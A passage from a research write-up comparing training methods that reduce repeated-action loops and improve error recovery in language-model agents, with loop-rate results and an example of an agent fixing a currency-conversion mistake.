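The Agent-R paper reports that agents trained with its method repeated the same sequence of actions substantially less often than agents trained on successful runs. Its explanation is that a successful run can contain useless repeats before it reaches the goal, and a model that imitates the run learns those too.

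Chen and colleagues tried a version of Agent-R's splicing on CodeGym with 1,000 training pairs. It lowered the loop rate from 57.3% to 52.3%, compared with 45.1% for DeLoop with the same number of pairs. They adapted the splicing to their own runs, so this result is weak evidence of how the full method would have performed.

ReflectPO trains on loops, but Li and Cai didn't report how often the trained agent looped. Hints about loops raised the overall score by 1.1 points on their own, but by only 0.1 when added to hints that compared two attempts. According to a language-model judge, the untrained Qwen3-8B corrected all its errors in about 14% of the runs that contained any. Ordinary reinforcement learning left that rate largely unchanged, and ReflectPO's rate was 2.7 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's. Even with ReflectPO, most runs with errors contained at least one that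 the agent never corrected.

One of Li and Cai's examples shows why recovery and repetition need separate measurements. An agent had to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 RMB. It converted the amount to 2,857.14 US dollars but entered 20,000 as the limit, and the tool accepted it. In its next thought, the agent recognised that it had used the wrong currency and called the same tool again with 2,857.14. Because there was no error message or exact repeat, this correction wouldn't show up as a lower loop rate, and a broad rule for near-duplicates might even count it as repetition.
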